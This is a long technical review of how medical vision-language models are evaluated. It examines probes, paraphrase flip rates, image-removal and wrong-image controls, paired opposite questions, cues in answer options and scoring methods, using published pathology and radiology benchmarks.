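Some of the gap comes from how models express answers. In the paper's appendix, MedGemma-27B has a prompted score of 36.4% on PathVQA, which is outside the range in the main text and well below the 50% expected from guessing. The model may have given replies that the scoring program couldn't interpret. On another benchmark, where guessing would score 25%, one model scored 6% when prompted and 88% with a probe. The prompted accuracy of InternVL3-1B, a small general model, changed by 10.5 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last,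 while its probe's accuracy changed by 2.1 points.

To remove the effect of badly formed replies, Nourbakhsh and colleagues counted the option to which each of three general models assigned the highest probability as that model's answer. The table shows accuracy on PathVQA in percent.

| Model | Written reply | Most probable option | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-V0-7B | 49.6 | 45.8 | 84.6 |
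| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 59.8 | 62.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 86.2 |

Most of the gap remains, so the form of the reply isn't the main reason for it. But the probe also has the advantage of training on up to 1,000 questions with their correct answers, while the prompted models get none. A question's wording affects the model's activations whether or not the model knows any pathology, so a probe that learns which phrasings tend to go with "no" can score well without using the image.

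### The missing control

As a check, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained the probe again without the images for two models, but only on the radiology benchmarks SLAKE and VQA-RAD. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Prompted, with image | Probe, with image | Probe, blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, SLAKE | 69.9 | 82.4 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, VQA-RAD | 68.1 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
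| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 76.6 | 84.1 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 69.6 | 75.3 | 68.4 |

Images raised the probes' accuracy by 7 to 16 points, so the activations contain image information relevant to the answer. But on VQA-RAD, a probe without the right image was about as accurate as the prompted model with it. A probe's accuracy advantage over prompting therefore can't be taken as a measure of hidden medical knowledge, even on these two benchmarks.

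The paper has no such control for PathVQA, where the lead is largest and the claim about knowledge is strongest. Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) come close to supplying one in *When Evidence Vanishes*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 9,751 PathVQA yes/no questions without images. The model then answered 85.5% of 3,362 test questions correctly, which is within the range of the four probes.

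They also fine-tuned the same model on PathVQA with images, which raised its accuracy from 62.2% to 88.6%, a gain of 26.4 points. When they tested it with blank images instead, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 82.3%, a gain of 25.6 points. Almost all of the gain therefore remained when the model couldn't see the test images.

*Medical Visual Question Answering* reports an almost even split of 8,145 "yes" and 8,189 "no" answers, so the model must have learned something subtler than which answer is more common. The likely source is the way the dataset's creators turned captions into questions, using mostly linguistic rules that *PathVQA* (2020) acknowledges "may not be diverse or robust enough". On one group of questions, mainly about cells, stains and whether an image "shows" something, the model that Lan and colleagues fine-tuned scored 94.9% with the image and about 91% without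 it.

The comparison isn't exact, because Lan and colleagues used almost ten times as many labelled questions as the probes had, and their training could change the model itself. A linear probe with 1,000 examples might learn fewer of the text patterns. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that probes needed only 50 examples to score above 71% on PathVQA, which suggests that the useful signal is easy to find. That signal could equally be pathology or a few strong patterns in the questions.

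Their other results mostly point to patterns specific to the dataset. Probes trained on other benchmarks scored only 54% to 63% on PathVQA, about the same as prompting. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to the special visual content of pathology. That may be part of the reason, but text patterns from one dataset would also fail to transfer. Medical training didn't reliably help either, since the general model scored higher than its medical version in 6 of 14 pairs. In one of their examples, a prompted model correctly wrote that an image "clearly shows lung tissue", so it had that knowledge, but the probe got the answer wrong.

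The fairest comparison gives both methods labelled data. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on PathVQA, ordinary prompting matched the probe. On SLAKE the probe stayed ahead, at 84.7% against 79.5%. On VQA-RAD it led by 70.3% to 59.5%. But the two models had averaged almost 70% on VQA-RAD when prompted before fine-tuning, so the training seems to have gone badly on that dataset.

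Nourbakhsh and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section than in their conclusion, noting that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers, or that the information amounts to clinical knowledge. Sadanandan and Behzadan's subtraction test is stronger in this respect, because they changed the activations and observed the effect on the answer. But their test measures the effect of wording, not whether the model read the film correctly.

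*MedProb* has no reworded questions, so it can't show what information a model holds when rewording changes its answer. A direct test would train two probes on one wording, one with images and one without, then apply both to questions whose answers change under a second wording. If the probe with images still predicted the correct answer when the model got it wrong, and the probe without images didn't, the model probably held the correct answer but the second wording kept it from giving that answer.

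## Pathology slides: the same accuracy with different answers

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pathology slides. They reworded the questions in one experiment and removed the slides in another. Rewording changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

The questions come from SlideBench, which *SlideChat* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test models on whole-slide images. These are scans of tissue at microscope resolution, with up to billions of pixels. One part of SlideBench has 7,827 four-option questions about tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. GPT-4 wrote them from pathology reports. Chen and colleagues then removed every question that at least three of four text-only models answered correctly, and five pathologists reviewed the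 rest. The other part, BCNB, has seven questions, such as whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors, repeated for breast biopsies from 1,058 patients.

Chen and colleagues also built a model, SlideChat, and trained it on 175,753 questions that GPT-4 had written in the same way about other slides. They reported that it answered 81.2% of the TCGA questions correctly. Other groups later measured its accuracy at 74.8% (Zhang and colleagues) and 75.0% (*SLICEChat*, 2026).

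### The rewording test

Zhang and colleagues tested four systems: SlideChat, the general-purpose vision-language models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and Qwen3, a text-only language model that received no slides. They used questions from both parts of SlideBench, in the original wording and in three sets of variants. The first set paraphrased the question, the second changed the framing with a different introductory sentence or an added line that gave the model a persona, and the third did both. The slide and the correct answer stayed the same.

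Paraphrasing didn't measurably change the accuracy of any of the four systems. The only measurable changes in accuracy came from giving Qwen3-VL a persona line. SlideChat was the most stable system, but it still changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. With paraphrase and new framing combined, 25% of answers changed and consistency fell to 0.57.

Zhang and colleagues define the flip rate as the fraction of items whose answer flips, but the rates they report are probably averages per pair of wordings. If only 25% of questions had ever changed answers, consistency could hardly have fallen below 0.75. This assumes that the flip rate and the consistency score describe the same system, in which case as many as 43% of the questions received more than one answer.

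In RoMed, by contrast, a fine-tuned version of LLaVA-Med lost 26 points on reworded pathology questions. SlideBench's original wording doesn't seem to have inflated any model's score. The paper doesn't give the number of questions in the test, so the test could have missed a loss of a point or two, but a loss as large as RoMed's would be visible even with 200 questions.

The result may not extend to other kinds of pathology model. *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that classify a slide by matching it to written descriptions of each diagnosis. Six pathologists had checked that the alternative descriptions meant the same thing, but performance still depended heavily on which one the models received. These models use the description as the classifier, so a poor description can affect every slide.

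Zhang and colleagues say the changing answers disqualify the models from clinical use, where the same case must yield the same diagnosis. Pathologists don't fully meet that standard either. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored the same samples on two days for a protein that helps to guide treatment, and changed 4.1% of their calls at one cutoff and 8.6% at another. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier work in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies after six months and repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign cases with atypical cells. A flip rate of 8% is therefore not unusual in itself. But the pathologists were judging tissue that is sometimes borderline, and it isn't clear that the models were given similarly difficult cases.

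### A model of guessing

A simple model shows how answers can change so often while accuracy stays level. Suppose a system knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among K options on the rest. Its accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ K.

After a rewording, it repeats the answers it knows and guesses afresh on the others. Two independent guesses agree with probability 1/K, so the flip rate per pair of wordings is

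flips = (1 − k)(1 − 1/K),

and the share of questions it gets right both times is k + (1 − k) ÷ K².

With k = 0.6 and K = 2, the formulas give the same figures as the earlier example of 100 yes/no questions: 80% accuracy, 20% flips, and 70% right both times. The system knows only 60% of the answers, but guessing adds 20 points under every wording, so a score can stay the same after rewording and still overstate knowledge.

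Exam boards have long corrected for guessing by deducting 1/(K − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, which makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, as *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) explains. In the guessing model, the corrected score is exactly k. The correction would lower SlideChat's score from 74.8% to 66.4%.

Repeated questions also expose guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a system guessing among five options has about one chance in ten million of being right ten times out of ten. But this works only if the system makes a new guess each time.

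### Predicted and observed flips

The formulas for accuracy and flip rate add up to 1, so under the guessing model a system should flip exactly as often as it is wrong, whatever the values of k and K. At 75% accuracy it should flip on 25% of pairs, and at 50% accuracy on 50% of them.

Zhang and colleagues give only the range of flip rates across systems, so the comparison is rough. SlideChat gets about 25% of the TCGA questions and nearly half of the BCNB questions wrong. It was the most stable system, so its flip rate under paraphrase was presumably the lowest in the range, about 8%. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), by members of the same group, reports scores of 48% and 55% for two sizes of Qwen3-VL on a related benchmark. Those scores would predict flips on about half of the pairs, but no system flipped on more than 23% under paraphrase.

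The systems flipped much less often than fresh guessing would produce, probably because most of their wrong answers stayed the same under both wordings. In the guessing model, the flip rate equals the share of answers that are wrong because of a fresh guess. If SlideChat was wrong on 25% of questions and flipped on 8%, it repeated its error under both wordings on the other 17%.

Stable biases produce such errors. The table shows a system that answers 60% of a set of yes/no questions from knowledge and guesses on the rest in one of three ways. Half of the correct answers are "yes". All figures are percentages.

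| How it guesses | Accuracy | Flips | Right both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Says "yes" 80% of the time | 80 | 13 | 74 |
| Always says "yes" | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Knowledge and accuracy are the same in all three rows, but the flips disappear as the bias grows. A flip rate therefore gives at best a lower limit on how much a model guesses. In multiple-choice tests, the bias may be towards a letter or towards whichever option sounds most typical, and rewording the question may not change either bias.

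Some evidence supports the other half of the model, the idea that flips happen mainly where a system is unsure. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of nonsense words in front of text-only exam questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks, but its chance of answering an individual question correctly changed by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points beyond what random variation would produce. Across the models they tested, this chance tended to change more on questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, though the association was modest (a correlation of 0.21 when they used separate trials to measure uncertainty and change). A model's uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

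If unsure answers flip more, agreement between wordings should help identify correct answers. In the example with k = 0.6 and K = 2, an answer that stays the same after one rewording is right 87.5% of the time (70 ÷ 80), while one that flips was originally right only half the time. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested this on MedGemma with images of colorectal tissue. Ranking the model's answers by their agreement across rewordings worked better than ranking them at random. But the agreement score was off by 0.37 on average as an estimate of the probability that an answer was right, so it can help decide which answers to check first but not how far to trust them.

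### Taking the slide away

The second experiment used 1,227 of the TCGA questions. Zhang and colleagues gave SlideChat each question with the correct slide, with no slide, and with the wrong slide. They also gave the questions without slides to Qwen2.5-7B, the language model that Chen and colleagues had built SlideChat on.

SlideChat answered 74.82% of the questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. Its accuracy also did not change measurably when it was given the wrong slide. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.52%, little better than the 40.7% expected from always choosing the most common letter. WSI-LLaVA, another model for whole slides, scored a few points lower without the slide.

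The 31-point gap between SlideChat without slides and Qwen2.5-7B must come from SlideChat's training. The option letters explain part of it. *SlideJev* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the options in four different orders, and SlideChat averaged 66.9%, 7.2 points below its score in the original order. Most of the advantage remained, so SlideChat must also have learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

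Some of that could come from medical knowledge. If a question names a type of tumour, a pathologist can often make a good guess at its grade before looking at the slide. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* defends such expectations as legitimate clinical knowledge, since real diagnosis combines them with what the tissue shows. But Chen and colleagues had already removed the questions that most of their text-only models could answer, so general medical knowledge shouldn't help a model much with the rest. Unlike those models, SlideChat was trained on nearly 176,000 questions from the same source. A likely explanation for much of the gain is that it learned regularities in how GPT-4 turned reports into questions and wrong options.

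Training on pathology has had a similar effect on at least one other model. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the pathology model Patho-R1 with the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On one benchmark, Patho-R1 scored 11.5 points higher with the images and 17.3 points higher without them.

SlideChat's lead in stability now looks less reassuring, because many of its stable answers probably came from the text. Those answers would still count as known under the guessing model.

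*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* found that SlideChat does use slides on other questions. The paper's benchmark, CleanSlide, has a subset that excludes questions that three general models could answer by majority vote without a slide. The table gives SlideChat's accuracy in percent.

| Questions | With slide | Without slide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SlideBench, TCGA (1,227 questions) | 74.8 | 74.4 |
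| SlideBench, BCNB | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| CleanSlide, screened subset | 44.7 | 41.0 |

Seeing the slide raises SlideChat's accuracy by six points on BCNB, which has the same seven questions for every patient, so the text can't reveal anything about an individual case. But its overall score is still poor. Chen and colleagues report 24.4% for random guessing, although the questions have two to four options and guessing should score about 38% by the counts they list. With the slide, SlideChat scores only 13 points above that 38%.

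### Limits and proposed controls

Zhang and colleagues tested only two models built for whole slides, on questions drawn mostly from TCGA. They tested no models trained to reason step by step or to explore a slide in stages. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that models may behave differently when they answer in free text. They conclude that benchmark scores are upper bounds on what a model reads from the slide. The TCGA result fits this conclusion, since the slide contributed almost nothing to a score of 74.8%.

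They also propose a minimum set of controls for future evaluations. For questions about slides, developers should report:

- accuracy without the slide and with the wrong slide
- accuracy after moving the options, and after replacing the correct one with "none of the above"
- the score from always giving the most common answer
- flip rates and consistency under paraphrase and new framing
- confidence intervals and random seeds for every headline comparison, preferably with an independent replication.

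Most of these need only a few extra runs of a model the developers already have. SlideChat scored below the 40.7% it would have got on the "none of the above" control by always choosing the most common letter.

The list should also include asking each question twice in the same wording, as SAIL Lab did with GPT-5-mini. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared reordering the answer options with repeating the identical question in several closed commercial models. In all but one, reordering changed the answers about as often as repeating the question did.

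## Right answers without the image, and wrong answers to the opposite question

A paraphrase test can't detect that a model answers "yes" to almost every question, as LLaVA-Rad did on the PadChest X-rays, or that it answers just as well without the image, as SlideChat did on one set of pathology questions. To detect these failures, researchers have to change the question so that the correct answer changes, or else change or remove the image.

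### Pairs with opposite answers

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ProbMed, a benchmark that pairs a question whose answer is "yes" with one about the same image whose answer is "no". A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

The benchmark has 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from two public collections. For images from research papers, GPT-4 extracted the findings and their positions from the captions. The chest X-rays already had labels. A program turned each entry into a question with the answer "yes", then swapped in a randomly chosen organ, finding or position to make a question with the answer "no". For example, if a brain CT shows a lesion in the right temporal lobe, one question is whether there is a lesion there, and the other is whether there is one in the right thalamus.

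A caption may not mention everything in an image, so a randomly chosen finding could be present after all. Two medical reviewers checked 1,090 of the questions with their answers and judged 97.8% correct. If the errors are spread at random, about 4% of question pairs contain at least one error.

VQA-RAD has no list of findings for each image, so Yan and colleagues had its question pairs written by hand. They used the 118 of its 272 closed test questions whose answer is "yes". Many of the new questions only negate the original, which makes them easier than ProbMed's.

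Yan and colleagues (2025) published results for twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o answered 69.9% of the individual VQA-RAD questions correctly but only 55.1% of the pairs. On ProbMed, its score fell from 76.3% to 55.6%. Across the twelve models, scores fell by an average of 30 points on VQA-RAD and 28 on ProbMed.

### How much of the loss is arithmetic

Pair scoring lowers the score of any model that guesses, even if the guesses have no bias. A program that tosses a coin gets 50% of yes/no questions right but only 25% of pairs. A program that always answers "yes" also gets 50% of the questions right, but it gets no pairs right.

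The guessing model used for the pathology slides also applies here, with k as the share of pairs that the tested model answers correctly without guessing. The tested model's average accuracy is k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, however it guesses. It gets both answers right in k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 of the pairs if it guesses at random, but in only k of them if it always guesses the same answer.

We can calculate k from the published average accuracy and compare both predictions with the published pair score. The table shows the results, in percent, for five models on the VQA-RAD pairs. RadFM and Med-Flamingo are medical models, and the others are general-purpose.

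| Model | Average accuracy | Pairs right | Predicted, coin tosses | Predicted, same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.1 | 54.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.1 | 44.9 | 44.7 | 26.3 |
| RadFM | 67.8 | 39.0 | 51.7 | 35.6 |
| LLaVA-v1 | 62.3 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 24.6 |
| Med-Flamingo | 61.0 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 22.0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini Pro lost almost exactly as much as coin tosses would cost them. Their losses are therefore no evidence of a yes-habit, though the average accuracies had already included a lot of credit for guessing. LLaVA-v1 is different. Of the 37 points it lost, 19 are arithmetic and the other 18 come from giving the same answer to both questions too often. (With only 118 pairs, the pair scores have a sampling error of four or five points, so the closest matches are partly luck.)

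The published figures also show how often each model gave the same answer to a question and its opposite. If every reply is a clear "yes" or "no", these are the pairs in which the model got exactly one question right. There were 35 such pairs out of 118 for GPT-4o and 94 for LLaVA-Med-v1. A paraphrase test would count matching answers as consistent, but here one of the two must be wrong.

These counts don't show whether the repeated answer was "yes" or "no", but Yan and colleagues' error analysis gives some indication for Gemini Pro on ProbMed. On questions about the position of a finding, 77% of its errors were accepting a false position and 23% were rejecting the true one. In the table that reports these percentages, four figures for GPT-4V on positions are identical to Gemini Pro's on findings, so one set is probably a copying error.

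The title's claim that models do worse than random applies to only some of the questions. GPT-4o scored 29.3% on findings, where random answers would score 35.7%, but its overall score of 55.6% was well above the 32.1% for random answers. A model can also score below random even if it can distinguish present findings from absent ones to some extent. For example, a model that answers "yes" for 95% of the findings that are present and 80% of those that are absent has an average accuracy of 57.5%. But if its answers within a pair are independent, it gets only 19% of pairs right (0.95 × 0.20), fewer than coin flips would.

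### Newer models and erased findings

GPT-4o still tops ProbMed's public leaderboard, so the leaderboard provides little evidence about current models. Related tests suggest that the problem persists. *Med-R2* (2026) reports that smaller models such as Hulu-Med-4B and Lingshu-7B are much less accurate on questions with misleading hints. Both belong to families that do well on the older benchmarks. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests for the opposite tendency, which is to choose answers that deny a finding. On direct questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma scored 31.5% and Qwen2.5-VL scored 30.2%.

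On ProbMed, a model may also answer "no" correctly without checking the image, because a randomly chosen finding sounds unlikely. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the question and changing the image. A program erased the lesion and filled the hole with matching tissue, so the correct answer to "Is there a polyp?" should change from "yes" to "no". Nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, found 83% to 89% of the real lesions but also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones as present.

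Some of those reports may have been reasonable. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images had been edited, still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, as often as many of the models did. Most of these readings involved images other than colonoscopies, so the colonoscopy results are the best evidence. In the colonoscopy images, the nine models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. A small model that Gurram had trained on edited images reported 1%, so the images apparently contained enough information to answer "no" correctly. The strongest models of 2026 still seem prone to confirming a polyp that the question mentions.

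### Four models without their images

Removing the image tests how well a model can answer from the text alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested the models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, without telling them that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

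That percentage is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and both accuracies include correct guesses. On a yes/no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies gives a fairer measure. The table does this for MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions, which have five options each, so the guessing score is 20%. The accuracies without images come from counts that Asadi and colleagues published. All figures are percentages.

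| Model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Margin above guessing kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |

Without the image, all three models still score much better than chance. But the model with the highest score also depends least on the text, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model relies on text cues.

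Gemini 3 Pro's figures also contradict one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. The model's accuracy was 37.9% without images and rose by 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a run with different instructions. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised this model's accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmark itself.

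A model that keeps 70% of its accuracy without the image may still read the image when there is one and fall back on the text when there isn't, so the 70% doesn't measure how often it ignores images. Asadi and colleagues make a similar point, and don't claim that models never use images.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on most types of question when the instructions said the image was missing and asked it to guess than when the image was removed without comment. A control that announces the missing image may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. Reading a model's explanation doesn't establish whether it used the image. On 200 other questions without images, the models described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time on average, without any sign of doubt.

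### A text-only model and the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test questions, the model scored higher than every large vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percentage points.

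The small model had trained on 100,000 answers from the same source and the radiologists hadn't, so the comparison doesn't measure skill in radiology. It shows that a model can outscore people who can read the films by using patterns in the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options. A good score on this benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a model can read X-rays, at least if it has trained on the benchmark's questions. The large models may not have learned those patterns, since they scored lower than the small one.

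Rewording the questions might not have revealed that the small model relies on cues. If those cues are in the answer options, or in which finding a question mentions, paraphrasing the question doesn't remove them.

### Questions that need the image

Some benchmark questions include a case history that nearly gives away the diagnosis. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared quiz questions from two medical journals. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

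Gu and colleagues then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Their text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" They also changed the options in two ways. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 20%.

| Answer options | With image | Without image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Same options in a different order | 70.9 | 32.0 |
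| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9 | 20.0 |

With the image present, GPT-5 got eight more questions right after the options were shuffled, probably by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also gained slightly, while the smaller o4-mini lost 3.4 points. So these scores didn't depend much on the position of the correct option, although a model's score can stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and as many change from wrong to right.

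Without the image, GPT-5 still scored almost 18 points above guessing. This advantage disappeared when the wrong options were replaced with ones from unrelated questions (last row), which suggests that much of it depended on the original set of options. A model that simply remembered the correct answer should still have picked it, unless it needed the original options to recognise the question.

The image nevertheless added 29 points. Another test in the study also suggests that GPT-5 used the images, though Gu and colleagues present the result as a failure. They replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers, so nearly all of its correct answers would have become wrong. GPT-5 must have answered correctly with both images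 in at least 35% of cases (83.3 + 51.7 − 100). Its accuracy may have fallen partly because the new images were harder to read.

### Cues in the answer options

The options can give away an answer by their form as well as their content. Question writers often make the correct option longer than the others, because it has to be precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such cues in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical image datasets. They ran 13 open-model configurations and averaged the results:

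| What the models received | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Image, question and options | 62.6 |
| Question and options | 54.0 |
| Image and options | 43.8 |
| Options only | 29.7 |

Random guessing would score about 22%, so the options alone were worth nearly eight points.

To test the length cue, Wang and colleagues took 306 questions in which the correct option was the longest. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite one or two wrong options, without changing their medical meaning, so that at least one became longer than the correct option. The question, the image and the correct option did not change. Average accuracy across 17 models fell by 6.58 points. Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points and MedGemma-27B lost 9.3, but GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8, which could be chance.

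The models' new choices support length as the explanation. They picked the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the rewriting had only made the questions more confusing, errors should have spread over all the wrong options. In another test, where the models saw only the options, Wang and colleagues had the correct option shortened instead, and the models picked it 6.8 points less often.

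The length cue had probably raised scores by less than 6.58 points, because the rewriting removed the cue that pointed to the correct answer and also added one that pointed to a wrong answer. The correct option was the single longest in only 22% of the questions that Wang and colleagues screened, so a 6.58-point effect on those questions would raise the score on the whole collection by about 1.4 points.

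They found similar effects for two other cues. Accuracy fell by 4.77 points after they removed wording about place or direction that made the correct option stand out, and by 3.50 points after they removed words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options. These tests reword the options while keeping their medical content. Tests like RoMed and *PSF-Med* reword only the question, so their approach would leave all three cues in place on a multiple-choice benchmark.

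### Keeping only the questions that models fail

One possible remedy is to remove every question that models can answer without the image. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach in building a 1,000-question subset, also called MedQA-MM, from 4,432 candidates. They selected questions that were difficult and depended on the image, and repaired or removed those with cues. Models score 5.21% on this subset without the images.

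The missing cues alone cannot explain a score of 5%. Most of the source questions have five options, so a model with no useful information should score at least 20%. The lower score suggests that the selection favoured questions that models had already answered wrongly.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-option questions with no image and no useful cues, and repeats the same default answer each time it is given a particular question. About 200 of its answers will be right by luck. If researchers remove those 200 questions, the model will score zero on the remaining 800, even though their text is no less helpful than before. Other models with similar defaults will also score below 20%. Refusals could lower the score too, but only about 2% of replies were unreadable across Wang and colleagues' broader tests.

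Asadi and colleagues used a similar filter, removing any question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 image questions. Luck alone could remove many questions, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would answer correctly on 49% of them. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the questions left in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, compared with 61.5% on the full set.

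Such filters also collect faulty questions, because nobody can reliably answer a question with a wrong reference answer. When medical experts reviewed 70 errors on the MedQA-MM subset, they blamed 29 on the question or its data and 15 on a failure to understand the image. The average score on the subset is 26.6% with all the information and 28.5% with the question text removed. The subset may help find hard cases, but its low scores don't show what models would get on ordinary questions without cues.

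### Diagnosing from the case description

Developers can argue that a correct answer without the image may still show medical knowledge. A pathologist, for example, can often guess a tumour's grade from its type. Wang and colleagues accept this argument and see clinical context as a problem only when it lets a model answer a question without using the skill it should test.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question from a Polish specialist exam about a head CT taken after an injury. It asks which statement about the condition shown is false. Four of the options describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The fifth attributes the bleeding to torn bridging veins, which cause bleeding under that membrane instead. A doctor could identify the false statement from knowledge of head injuries alone, without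 looking at the scan or knowing how to read CT.

Pokrywka and colleagues sorted the exam's 286 image questions by how much each depends on the image. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly with reasoning switched on.

| Questions | Without image | With image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text sufficient, or text and image both needed (146) | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| Mainly dependent on the image (140) | 54.3 | 73.6 |

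On the first group, the model scores more than 80% from the text alone. Nearly all of those questions include clinical information such as symptoms or test results, so the score seems to show some medical knowledge. But it is weak evidence of image reading, because the image adds only 3.4 points. The 19-point gain on the second group is much better evidence that the model can read images.

The model's score of 54.3% without images in the second group is harder to explain, because those questions contain no substantial clinical information. With reasoning switched off, it scored 42.9% without images and 72.1% with them. Reasoning added 11 points when the model had only the text and hardly anything when it also had the image. Some of that gain may come from medical deductions like the one about the bridging veins, and some from working out which option the examiners probably intended.

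The reply is weakest for cues with no medical content. Knowing that the longest option is often correct helps in any exam and requires no medical knowledge. The reply also applies poorly to most of VQA-RAD's questions, which come without a case history. If a model correctly answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" without the image or any information about the patient, it may know how common the condition is in such datasets, but it can't know whether this patient has one.

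## When the fault lies in the test: scoring, bad paraphrases and chance

Some failures on reworded questions may come from rigid scoring, faulty paraphrases or chance rather than from gaps in a model's medical knowledge.

### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, examined how much of language models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how programs score their replies. They tested seven general-purpose models on six text benchmarks, putting the questions, unchanged, into 12 prompt templates. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction to choose an answer, the option labels and the required reply format.

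The answers were marked in two ways. The first used fixed rules that varied by benchmark. On multiple-choice sets, the program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options rather than scoring a written reply. On a set of questions about stories, it counted the words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half marks against "50 years". The second used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the reply matched the reference in meaning.

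The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't lie more than about 2.5 points apart.)

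The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows how well the rankings of four open models agreed across templates on average, where 1 means that every template gives the same order.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On a mathematics benchmark, where the rule-based program recognises equivalent formulas, both methods gave 0.96. So rules can work well if they allow for different ways of writing the same answer.

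Better scoring didn't remove every change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The researchers present this as high agreement, but for the other 27%, some templates produced correct replies and others produced wrong ones, even though the models ran without randomness.

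A question counts towards that 27% if just one of its 12 replies differs from the rest. On ARC-Challenge the share was 14%, but the paper's agreement statistic suggests that only about 4% of template pairs gave different results, assuming the usual accuracy of 90%.

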